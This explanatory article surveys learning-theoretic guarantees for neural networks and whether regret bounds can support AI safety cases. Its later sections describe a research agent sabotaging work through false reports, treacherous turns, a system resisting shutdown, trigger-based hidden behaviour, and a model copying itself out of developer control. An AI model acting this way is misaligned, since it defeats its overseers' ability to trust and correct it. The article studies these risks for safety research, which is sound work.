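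In all these cases the prior comes from the training data. Training may also involve its own prior. If gradient descent roughly performs a Bayesian update on the distribution of randomly initialised weights, that initial distribution could be the prior that Kosoy leaves unspecified. The regret of an exact Bayesian mixture over weights would then be a guide to the regret of trained networks.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, shows that this regret can be much smaller than the number of weights suggests. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes its main quantity, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, in terms of volume. Take all the weights whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. By the dominance argument, the mixture's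 expected regret after $n$ examples is at most about

$$n\varepsilon+\lambda\ln\frac1\varepsilon,$$

and setting $\varepsilon=1/n$ gives $1+\lambda\ln n$.

In a regular statistical model, moving the $d$ weights away from the optimum in any direction raises the loss quadratically. The volume then shrinks like $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$. A coin has one unknown number, which gives the $\tfrac12\ln n$ for coins. Neural networks are not regular. In the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ with the right answer $ab=1$, the best weights form a curve, and moving along it leaves the loss unchanged. Only moving off the curve raises the loss, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. After 10,000 examples, $\lambda\ln n$ is 4.6 nats instead of 9.2.

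For a million weights and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $(d/2)\ln n$ is about 5.4 million nats. Guessing every label uniformly at random gives a total log loss of only about 115,000 nats, so the regular formula's bound is vacuous. The singular formula gives a non-vacuous bound when $\lambda$ is below about 10,600. These figures are rough because the theory holds for large $n$ and leaves out smaller terms.

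The same theory describes how a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions. According to *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), the negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight is $n$ times the lowest loss in the region plus $\lambda\ln n$, ignoring smaller terms and a constant shared by all regions. Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the region's learning coefficient. If one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient 10 lower, the simpler, less accurate solution has more posterior weight until there are about 9,100 examples, after which the more accurate one has more.

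### Regret set by the weight near the truth

Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, prove a bound that needs no large-$n$ approximation. Let $\Theta_0$ be the set of weights whose predictions diverge from the true source by at most $\varepsilon^2$ bits per symbol, and let $w(\Theta_0)$ be its total prior weight. The mixture's expected regret over $n$ symbols is at most

$$n\varepsilon^2+\log_2\frac{1}{w(\Theta_0)}.$$

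The bound is nonuniform, meaning that it differs between true sources in the same class. It can be far smaller than the earlier bound of 32 million bits for a million 32-bit weights, which came from counting every setting separately. If only 1,000 of the weights affect the predictions, the settings that agree with the comparator have a total prior probability of $2^{-32{,}000}$, and the bound falls to 32,000 bits. Feder and colleagues argue that deep networks succeed because the functions they can represent vary widely in complexity. In a linear model, all functions are about equally complex.

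They also estimate the weight from local curvature. If the predictions are sensitive to only $k$ of $d$ directions in weight space, the main part of the regret is

$$\frac k2\big(\log_2 n+\log_2 d\big)$$

bits. With $k=1{,}000$ and $n=d=10^6$ this is about 20,000 bits, or 0.02 per symbol. If all directions mattered, it would be 20 bits per symbol.

The other directions have to be extremely flat, though. If each weight can range from −1 to 1, the condition in this example limits their curvature per symbol to about $7\times10^{-10}$. The limit gets stricter as $n$ grows, so some directions that were flat enough at first no longer are, and $k$ rises. Experiments have found many curvatures close to zero in trained networks, but proving a bound requires knowing how close. The theorem also assumes a realisable setting.

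### Where gradient descent departs from the posterior

These bounds apply to a mixture of networks, but training normally produces a single network, whose loss can be much higher. Suppose two equally weighted networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label. The mixture assigns it 0.5, so its log loss is 0.69 nats. A network picked at random from the two has an average log loss of 1.20 nats.

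Feder and colleagues suggest closing this gap with Langevin dynamics, a version of stochastic gradient descent that adds random noise to every step. With small enough steps and enough time, the network's weights become samples from the posterior. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained this way then approximates the mixture. But nobody knows in general how long the sampling takes for a large network, and ordinary training doesn't add this noise.

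The best-known evidence on ordinary training comes from Chris Mingard and colleagues, who concluded in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent is almost a Bayesian sampler. They trained small networks many times from random starting points and recorded how often each function appeared, defining a function as a particular set of labels on a small test set. They compared these frequencies with estimates of each function's probability if one draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the training data. The two agreed closely for several architectures and data sets, and both were much higher for simple functions with low error. The choice of optimiser and its settings caused smaller differences.

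A close correlation between a trained network and the ideal agent on small problems doesn't give the network the agent's regret bound, because the bound depends on the cases where the two disagree. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours. Hoogland likewise says that treating gradient descent as idealised Bayesian learning leaves a gap. He proposes using the theory to make predictions and then checking them on real networks.

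Parities show how far a trained network can fall short of the ideal agent. A Bayesian mixture over all parities of 100 bits has a total regret of at most 100 bits. A mixture over the finite-precision weights of a network that can express these parities has a larger but still fixed bound, so its regret per example goes to zero. Gradient descent on the same network, with the slight noise that Abbe and Sandon's theorem requires, does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps, and loses about one bit per example. The prior, the data and the architecture are the same in both cases. A theorem that transfers the Bayesian bound to gradient descent must therefore exclude such targets.

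## Would accurate predictions of training serve better than guarantees?

Guarantees for trained networks have so far required enormous width, a simple kind of target, or a compressed copy of the network. Some theorists conclude that the field should instead aim for formulas that predict what training will do, and test them on real runs. A prediction can fail in some cases and still be useful, whereas a bound must hold in every case its assumptions allow, including those that never come up in practice.

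### The case against bounds

Hoogland, who favours singular learning theory, argues that bounds serve mainly as "political benchmarks", which theorists use to outdo one another, and that they offer little insight into the systems people care about. He would rather see theorists explain what experimenters observe, such as double descent, in which test error rises as a network approaches the size needed to fit its training data, then falls as the network grows further.

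The lazy-regime theorems partly support his complaint, because the June 2026 results have an optimal rate but can be vacuous until there are trillions of examples. The complaint applies less well to other work. Compression bounds are non-vacuous for some real networks, and the theorem on parities identifies targets that gradient descent cannot learn. Critics also replied that singular learning theory had itself not yet predicted much about real networks.

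### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict measurable quantities such as the loss, the curvature and the overall structure of the weights. They note that classical theory gives complete guarantees for simple convex models, but that deep networks do better than such guarantees can explain. They favour research that puts "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds", and offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

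**Solvable cases.** Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Take the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ with $x=1$, the right answer $s$ and half the squared error as the loss. If both weights start equal, their product $u=ab$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

Starting from $u=0.001$, the product gets halfway to $s$ at time 3.5 when $s=1$ and at time 23 when $s=0.1$. With suitable data and starting weights, a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions between its layers, behaves like many such pairs side by side, so it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

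Networks of infinite width or depth are easier to analyse than finite ones. Many theorists think of real networks as noisy approximations to infinite ones, according to Simon and colleagues, who call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. It would be false if finite size brought some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

In experiments, the test loss of large models falls as a power of the computation, data and number of weights used. If the exponent for computation is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%. Experimenters also found the edge of stability before theorists explained it.

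With the maximal-update scaling, the best step size stays nearly constant as a network gets wider, so developers can tune a narrow network and use the same step size on a wide one. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one. However, the theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

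Networks with different designs often end up behaving in much the same way. For example, some image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

These examples vary in how much theory they contain. A scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict its exponent from the data and architecture. They list this among ten open problems they expect a mechanics of learning to solve within a decade.

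They think statistical learning theory addresses the right questions, such as how training selects a good function from an enormous class, but that answering them requires a close study of training itself. They also hope that learning mechanics will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, but they expect it to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. They accept this in exchange for a simple theory, though someone who wants a guarantee may be worried about exactly those cases.

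### A convex bound that predicts loss curves

The most instructive example uses a bound as a prediction. Developers usually change the step size on a schedule during training. The cosine schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave. The "warmup-stable-decay" schedule, or wsd, holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss suddenly drops. Developers found these schedules by trial and error.

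Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared real loss curves with a bound that Defazio and colleagues had proved in 2023 for stochastic gradient descent on convex losses. Let step $t$ have size $\gamma\eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the schedule and $\gamma$ is the base step size. Let $F$ be the expected loss, $D$ the distance from the starting weights to a comparator $u$, and $G_t^2$ a limit on the average squared length of the gradient. Two sums over the steps from $k$ to the end keep the formula short: $S_k=\eta_k+\dots+\eta_T$ and $Q_k=\eta_k^2G_k^2+\dots+\eta_T^2G_T^2$. The bound is then

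$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_T)-F(u)] \;\le\; \frac{D^2+\gamma^2Q_1}{2\gamma S_1} \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k<T}\frac{\eta_k\,Q_k}{S_k\,S_{k+1}}.$$

If the step sizes and gradient bounds are constant, the first term is the regret bound for online gradient descent divided by $T$, which bounds the loss at the average of all the weights reached during training. The second term is added to extend the guarantee to the final weights, which are the ones developers keep. Large steps near the end make this term bigger because few steps remain to average out their noise.

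With $D=G_t=1$, 10,000 steps and the best $\gamma$ for each schedule, the bound is 0.033 for a constant step size, 0.022 for wsd with a cooldown over the last fifth of the run, and 0.020 for a step size lowered steadily from the start. The bound also reproduces the sudden drop. In the wsd run, it falls from 0.039 at step 8,000, when the cooldown begins, to 0.022 at the end. Without the cooldown, it would fall only to about 0.038.

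Schaipp and colleagues found that these theoretical curves closely match the shape of the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) of a 210-million-weight language model similar to Meta's Llama. The bound also implies that the best $\gamma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ and is about twice as large for the cosine schedule as for wsd. Earlier experiments had found both patterns. A more common type of bound, on the lowest loss reached during the run, did not resemble the real curves.

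Nobody knows $D$ or $G_t$ for a language model, but the formula can still help developers choose step sizes. If the gradient limit is a constant $G$, the best $\gamma$ equals $D/G$ times a number that depends only on the schedule and its length. $D/G$ therefore cancels in the ratio of the best $\gamma$ values for two schedules, so a developer who has tuned $\gamma$ for one schedule can calculate it for the other.

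Schaipp and colleagues tested this on a model with 124 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps. According to the formula, switching from wsd with a 20% cooldown to a steady decrease should roughly double the best $\gamma$. The results from a grid of training runs matched this prediction almost perfectly. The steady decrease reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

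They also used the formula to extend training. Suppose a developer has tuned wsd for 50,000 steps and then extends the run to 100,000 or 200,000. A longer run needs smaller steps, and the formula gives a factor of 0.525 or 0.375 respectively by which to multiply the step size after step 40,000, just before the original cooldown would have begun. For the 124- and 210-million-weight models, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the step size unchanged. Matching that gain through longer training alone would have taken about 6% more steps in the shorter run and 7.25% more in the longer one.

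### Why a matching shape is not a guarantee

The proof of the formula assumes a convex loss, but a language model's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the real loss stays at or below the curve. The theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent, but the language models were trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain the close match, though they cite evidence that the losses of neural networks may be reasonably close to convex.

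Even if the theorem did apply, the bound could be vacuous. The height of the curve is arbitrary because $D$ and $G_t$ were set to 1. With $D=1{,}000$ and $G_t=10$, every value is 10,000 times larger if $\gamma$ is again the best choice, so the wsd bound at the end of the run is about 216. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. The curve would still have the same shape, so it would lead to the same advice about changing schedules.

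The sudden drop is clearly visible only if the typical length of the gradients stays roughly constant during training, rather than shrinking like $1/\sqrt t$ or $1/t$. The formula's success therefore depends partly on an empirical fact about language models, which the theorem takes as an input.

The match is probably more than a coincidence, however, because the sudden drop in loss during the cooldown doesn't require anything peculiar to neural networks. Schaipp and colleagues also found it on worst-case convex problems they computed for runs of 60 steps, and when they ran gradient descent on a simple convex function of two variables.

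### Adam as an online learner

Regret can also yield a valid, though weaker, theorem about non-convex losses. In 2023, Ashok Cutkosky, Harsh Mehta and Francesco Orabona treated the choice of each update, rather than the choice of weights, as the online learning problem. The learner picks an update $\Delta_t$ and incurs a loss of $\langle g_t,\Delta_t\rangle$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at a random point on the line between the old and new weights. On average, this inner product equals the change in the training loss, whether or not the training loss is convex. It is also linear in $\Delta_t$, so the usual regret bounds apply.

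Now compare the learner with one that repeats the same update of length $D$ for $T$ steps, in the direction opposite to the average gradient. If $R_T$ is the regret, rearranging its definition gives, on average over the random points,

$$\Big\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g_t\Big\| = \frac{F(w_0)-F(w_T)+R_T}{DT}.$$

The training loss can't keep falling forever, so a learner with low regret eventually reaches a region where the gradients nearly cancel. That region may still be bad, like the point $(0,0)$ in the two-weight network.

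Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues showed in 2024 that Adam can be read as an online learner of this kind. Each update is roughly the one that would have done best on past gradients, with a penalty on large updates and less weight on older gradients. This helps explain Adam's design, but the regret in this analysis compares sequences of updates, so it doesn't measure how far the trained network is from the best setting of its weights.

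### New scales and rare events

Defenders of guarantees can reply that a prediction fitted to past runs carries no warranty for a larger one. Suppose two candidate laws for the loss after $x$ units of computation are

$$3x^{-0.05} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5+2.5\,x^{-0.0625}.$$

Between 1 and 1,000 units they differ by less than 0.01, so ordinary variation between runs could hide the difference. The difference grows to 0.05 at a million units and 0.12 at a billion. Similarly, experiments on models with at most 210 million weights can't show whether the convex formula still works for models a thousand times larger.

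Predictions of average loss also reveal little about rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a million and a loss of 1,000, it adds only 0.001 to the average. A forecast accurate to 0.01 would look equally good with or without it. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare to appear in random samples can become much more likely when the inputs change.

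Bounds have some of the same weaknesses. A theorem covers a larger model only if its assumptions still hold there, and most certificates for trained networks assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. A bound on average loss can be low even when a rare disaster is possible, and so can a forecast. A good record of predictions is probably enough for choosing a step size, because a mistake wastes some computation and is soon noticed. For rare failures, we need to bound or estimate the probability of the failures themselves.

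### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, tries to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights using what it calls heuristic arguments, a approach between testing and proof. ARC's *Research update* describes a heuristic estimator as a program that uses arguments to form a "subjective expected value" of a quantity. Further arguments can change this estimate, whereas they could not overturn a valid proof.

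One of ARC's examples is counting twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. About 7.2% of the numbers near one million are prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%, and accounting for all larger primes brings it to about 0.69%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but estimates of this kind agree well with actual counts.

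To prove results about small transformers, researchers had to assume that many small, unexplained effects all push in the worst direction. With a heuristic estimate, they can instead assume that unexplained effects are unrelated and mostly cancel, until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. However, an estimate may be wrong without any warning, and ARC's researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a good heuristic estimator.

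The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more concrete goal, which is to beat random sampling at understanding a network's outputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for randomly weighted MLPs, plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over normally distributed inputs.

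Their algorithm describes the distribution of values in each layer by its cumulants, starting with the means and covariances, without running the network on any input. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The algorithm updates the cumulants layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes them in a simple, exact way. Nonlinear functions also change them (a ReLU raises the mean of a standard normal value from 0 to about 0.40), but the algorithm has to approximate their effect.

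If the algorithm keeps cumulants up to order $K$, its mean squared error falls like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. For small enough $\varepsilon$, reaching a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. Wu and colleagues prove this for polynomial activations and a fixed number of layers. The theorem bounds the average error over random weights, so the estimate for an individual network can still be far off.

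Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its algorithm with sampling on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, counting arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000, and with four by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, they fell behind sampling when they kept fourth-order cumulants. The paper also acknowledges that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

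The results for rare events are the most relevant to the defenders' objection. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities near one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%. A sample of 5,695 inputs has a 1% chance of containing at least one such event.

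Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can also train a network on them. In principle, this could teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in its training data. So far Wu and colleagues have shown only that this method can train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16, slightly less efficiently than ordinary training does.

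Training also makes the estimates unreliable. In a random wide network, the values in each layer are close to normally distributed, and low-order cumulants capture most of their difference from a normal distribution. In a trained network, particular higher-order patterns can matter much more, and the algorithm cannot identify which ones to track. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part selected by training and a random remainder. They expect that finding the structure will require access to the whole course of training. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes designing good methods for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The contest, which ARC runs with AIcrowd, therefore starts with random networks. Entrants must predict each unit's average activation more accurately than sampling does with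 similar compute.

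## What would a regret bound tell us about the safety of a trained system?

A regret bound could support a simple argument that a trained system is safe, without anyone having to understand how the network works inside. The argument requires an objective on which any system that performs well is safe, and a proof that training produces a system with low regret on that objective. If some comparator performs well on it, the trained system performs almost as well, so it is safe.

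Kosoy's research programme follows this plan. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she says that a proof can't give absolute confidence but reduces the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions of a mathematical model. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Checking the assumptions may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology as well as computer science.

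The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants proofs of guarantees like this for agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models, rather than for stand-ins such as Solomonoff's predictor. One open problem in *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, is to find a prior that favours simple hypotheses and still allows a computer to find the best plan and calculate the Bayesian regret in polynomial time. A solution would give theorists a more realistic ideal agent, but they would still have to show that gradient descent produces something close to it.

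### Choosing the objective

An objective that guarantees safety is hard to state. One of Kosoy's proposals starts from what she calls the Hippocratic principle, that an AI helping a person with a task should not make failure more likely than it would be without the AI. The person and the AI share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either types or lets the person type. The person regularly reports how likely they think success and failure are over the next hour, day or month. The AI learns to predict what the person would do and how they would later judge the result.

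The AI draws, say, five courses of action from its model of the person's behaviour and picks the one with the best forecast. It doesn't choose from all possible actions, because the one with the best forecast may be something she would never do. If her own chance of disaster in the next hour is 1%, the chance that any of the five is disastrous is at most 5%, so the AI's risk is no higher even if it always picks the worst. The AI takes over only when it can show that the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. This calculation has to allow for errors in the AI's predictions, which a regret bound would limit. But the 1% comes from the person's own forecasts, so the argument also assumes that she judges the danger accurately.

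Standard theory also defines reward in terms of what the agent observes, while people care about things an agent may never observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria, one of Kosoy's examples. An agent could estimate this number from its observations, but low regret on the estimate doesn't imply low regret on the actual number. Suppose reports of malaria stop, and the agent's prior gives a 90% probability that the disease has gone and 10% that the clinics have stopped reporting. The estimate is low in both cases, so the agent scores well even if the disease is still spreading.

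### Errors that a bound on the total allows

Even with a perfect objective, a regret bound limits only the total loss. An average regret of 0.001 over a million decisions allows 1,000 failures with a loss of 1 each, if the comparator makes none. The failures may be spread evenly over the run or all come when they do the most damage.

Assigning a larger loss to disasters doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a disaster has a loss of $B$, and the regret bound over $T$ decisions with losses between 0 and $B$ is $B\sqrt T$. Dividing by $B$ shows that the bound allows up to $\sqrt T$ more disasters than the comparator has. Over a million decisions, that is 1,000 more disasters, whatever the value of $B$.

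A good record doesn't rule out a long run of errors either. If the bound is 1,000 errors and the learner has made only 100 in its first 900,000 decisions, it can get the next 900 wrong without violating the bound. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepted this point when discussing one of his own proposals, but replied that if 1,000 bad answers in a row are possible, a user can ask 1,001 times. He added that this would probably still take only a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. Asking repeatedly works if the user needs one good answer and can recognise it, but not if the system acts on every answer.

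A system that makes many decisions needs a very low error rate to make even one failure unlikely. An error probability of at most $10^{-8}$ per decision is enough to keep the chance of any failure in a million decisions below 1%. Establishing this rate by testing, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 million independent examples without an error. A compression bound needs far more examples because it has to hold for every network with an equally short description. For a network of 3,000 bits, about the size of the compressed digit classifier, the same guarantee takes roughly 200 billion error-free examples.

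These calculations also assume that nobody chooses inputs to make the system fail. AISI warns that arguments from average behaviour "do not provide high assurance" if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states.

### When an average is good enough

In 2021 Christiano described a setting where a guarantee about averages is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Developers can then keep training the system while people use it, and correct a bad tendency before it does much harm. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes, states the condition as two limits, one on the harm any single action can do and one on the delay (perhaps one to three months) before new data enter training.

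The delay affects the regret bound. Suppose the developers retrain after every $k$ decisions, so the system makes each block of $k$ decisions with the same weights. We can treat a block as one round of online gradient descent. There are $T/k$ rounds, and the gradient of a block's total loss is at most $kG$, so for convex losses

$$R_T \;\le\; D\cdot kG\cdot\sqrt{T/k} \;=\; DG\sqrt{kT}.$$

With $D=G=1$ and 100 million decisions, the regret bound is 10,000 if the developers retrain after every decision and one million if they retrain after every 10,000 decisions. If one unit of loss costs \$10, retraining less often raises the limit on the total extra cost from \$100,000 to \$10 million. The higher limit averages ten cents per decision, which may be acceptable for a system that recommends films.

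The condition fails if one mistake can do lasting damage. AISI gives the example of automated AI research, where a single error could let a model copy itself out of the developer's control, and retraining the original would not correct the copy. Even when the stakes are low, somebody has to score the system's decisions correctly, or continued training will reinforce the wrong behaviour.

### A safety case based on debate

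Debate is one proposal for scoring work that people can't easily check. One AI system defends an answer, another points out flaws in it, and a judge decides which made the better case. The hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy, because lies should be easier to expose than to defend.

In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the research by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims: training has made the agent good at the debate game, good play implies that it is honest in most cases, it stays honest during deployment, and the company can tolerate the remaining errors. The argument infers safety from performance on the debate objective, and the fourth claim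 is the low-stakes condition.

The claim that the agent plays well depends on convergence. Theorems about debate typically describe an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. As AISI notes, they apply to a trained system only if training has come close enough to that equilibrium. Training can also stall at a bad point, as the two-weight network did when it started at $(0,0)$. AISI lists as related open problems whether learning theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

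Buhl and colleagues rely on online training to keep the agent honest during deployment. The developers continue to train the agent on its current work, so the training data change along with its tasks. But this bounds only the average regret. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 version of debate, aims to guarantee honesty in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the agent reports 10,000 results, ten of them may be dishonest. Ten random mistakes might do little damage to a research programme, but an agent that wanted to sabotage it could be dishonest about the ten results that matter most.

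AISI asks for ways to make these remaining cases less dangerous. Developers might restrict what the system can do in them, or apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries one out. The system could also abstain from questions where it might be unsafe, but then the developers would get no training data on its answers to those questions. AISI therefore wants a method of abstaining that lets the overseer learn as much as possible and keeps total regret bounded.

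### Systems that pursue another goal

Safety researchers worry especially about inner misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal other than its training objective. They often compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraceptives. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) describes a system that appears to perform well in training and then, after deployment, competently pursues goals nobody intended. Demski calls this a treacherous turn, whether or not the system deceives anyone deliberately.

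If a regret bound covered deployment, it would limit the harm from such a system whatever its goal, because harmful behaviour would add to its loss. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued in 2021 that for capable learners, proving such a bound would itself require solving the problem of hidden goals. If a training method can produce systems that turn against its objective, no theorem can guarantee that all of them have low regret. The theorem has to assume some feature of the method that prevents misalignment, and its proof has to show that the feature works. Byrnes finds it suspicious that existing regret proofs never mention such problems, and he expects proofs about more capable algorithms to discuss them at length.

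Byrnes accepts that a learner which only reweights a list of hypotheses may have no goals of its own. But he doubts that such a learner could match people at inventing new concepts. He thinks this requires something like reinforcement learning applied to thoughts, in which the learner tries out ideas and pursues the promising ones. A system that makes plans to understand a subject better might conclude that it should stop anyone from switching it off.

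Kosoy replied that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has vanishing average regret under some natural prior. This could be true of the algorithms Byrnes has in mind, but proving it might still require dealing with misalignment. Vanishing average regret also permits occasional disasters, so her reply is strongest when the stakes are low.

A comment on Demski's prospectus suggests that the proof would have to cover the search for a good system. If the objective, the prior and the data are all correct, the best possible system is safe, and the danger is that the search doesn't find it. Gradient descent involves such a search, unlike an exact Bayesian update.

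### An imitator that asks for help

Even an exact Bayesian learner can give weight to hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then fail. Michael Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee against this in 2021. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the result, describes an AI that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. The theorem assumes that the true model is among those the AI considers. It does not require the environment to reset, so it also covers irreversible mistakes.

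The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose three models assign action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and action B probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2.

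If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Let $\pi(a)$ be the demonstrator's probability of taking action $a$, and let $q$ be the probability of asking. Including the times when the demonstrator acts, the total probability of $a$ is at most

$$\pi(a)+q\,\pi(a)=(1+q)\,\pi(a).$$

In a simplified case, the probabilities of asking add up to at most $Q$ over a run. Multiplying these factors then shows that any event is at most $e^Q$ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator had acted throughout. For $Q=3$ the factor is about 20, so a disaster with a probability of one in a million under the demonstrator has a probability of at most about one in 50,000 under the imitator. The actual theorem likewise shows that events unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, and that requests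 for help quickly become rarer.

This is a guarantee about single disasters, but it can require a huge number of questions. In the comments on the post, Christiano imagined a list of $N$ hypotheses and a series of $N$ decisions, where exactly one hypothesis disagrees with the others on each decision. The one that disagrees is wrong on every decision but one, where it is the true hypothesis and following the majority would be catastrophic. The AI can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. With a million equally weighted hypotheses it asks a million questions, while a Bayesian mixture that only predicts has a regret of at most 20 bits. The number of questions grows like $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, while the regret bound grows only like $\ln(1/w)$. Christiano thought $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a realistic model of a person.

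Kosoy responded with a sketch of a better method, for a demonstrator who always acts predictably and has two possible actions. It assumes that malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and that the truth has a weight of at least $\delta$. The AI acts if the hypotheses favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than $\varepsilon$, or if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks. Malign hypotheses can't create such a majority by themselves. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, each eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least $\delta$. The number of questions is therefore of order

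$$\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta},$$

or about 1,000 for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for predictable demonstrators, but thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more.

### Whether the guarantee carries over to deep learning

Cohen's imitator compares many hypotheses, whereas ordinary training produces one network. Under the same post, Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "inner alignment", debated how much this difference matters. Kosoy expects every effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, meaning that it satisfies a good sample complexity bound for some rich prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be roughly Bayesian at some level, but thought it might just find the single most probable hypothesis, which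 would leave the AI with no other hypotheses to compare it with. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they may not disagree when it matters.

Kosoy also proposed training a network to be a cautious predictor, using artificial environments drawn from a chosen prior. If the true probabilities of the outcomes are $q_i$ and the network predicts $p_i$, it receives a reward of

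$$1-(1-a)\,\max_i\frac{p_i+b}{q_i+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants between 0 and 1. Asking the user instead earns 0. With $a=0.1$ and a tiny $b$, a prediction earns a positive reward only if it overestimates no outcome's probability by more than about 11%. Developers could compare the network's performance with the theoretical optimum before using it in the real world.

Hubinger objected that a network with a high reward in training may not be pursuing that reward. It might, for example, behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Testers can't produce this trigger, but it might appear in the world later. Kosoy answered that developers only need to make failure very unlikely. If deployment is like one more training run, the chance that a network behaves well in $n$ runs and fails in the next is at most $1/(n+1)$, because a single failure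 is equally likely to occur in any of the $n+1$ runs. With 1,000 runs, each as long as the deployment, the bound is about 0.1%. Kosoy conceded that so much testing would be prohibitively expensive, but saw the argument as evidence that a cheaper solution might exist.

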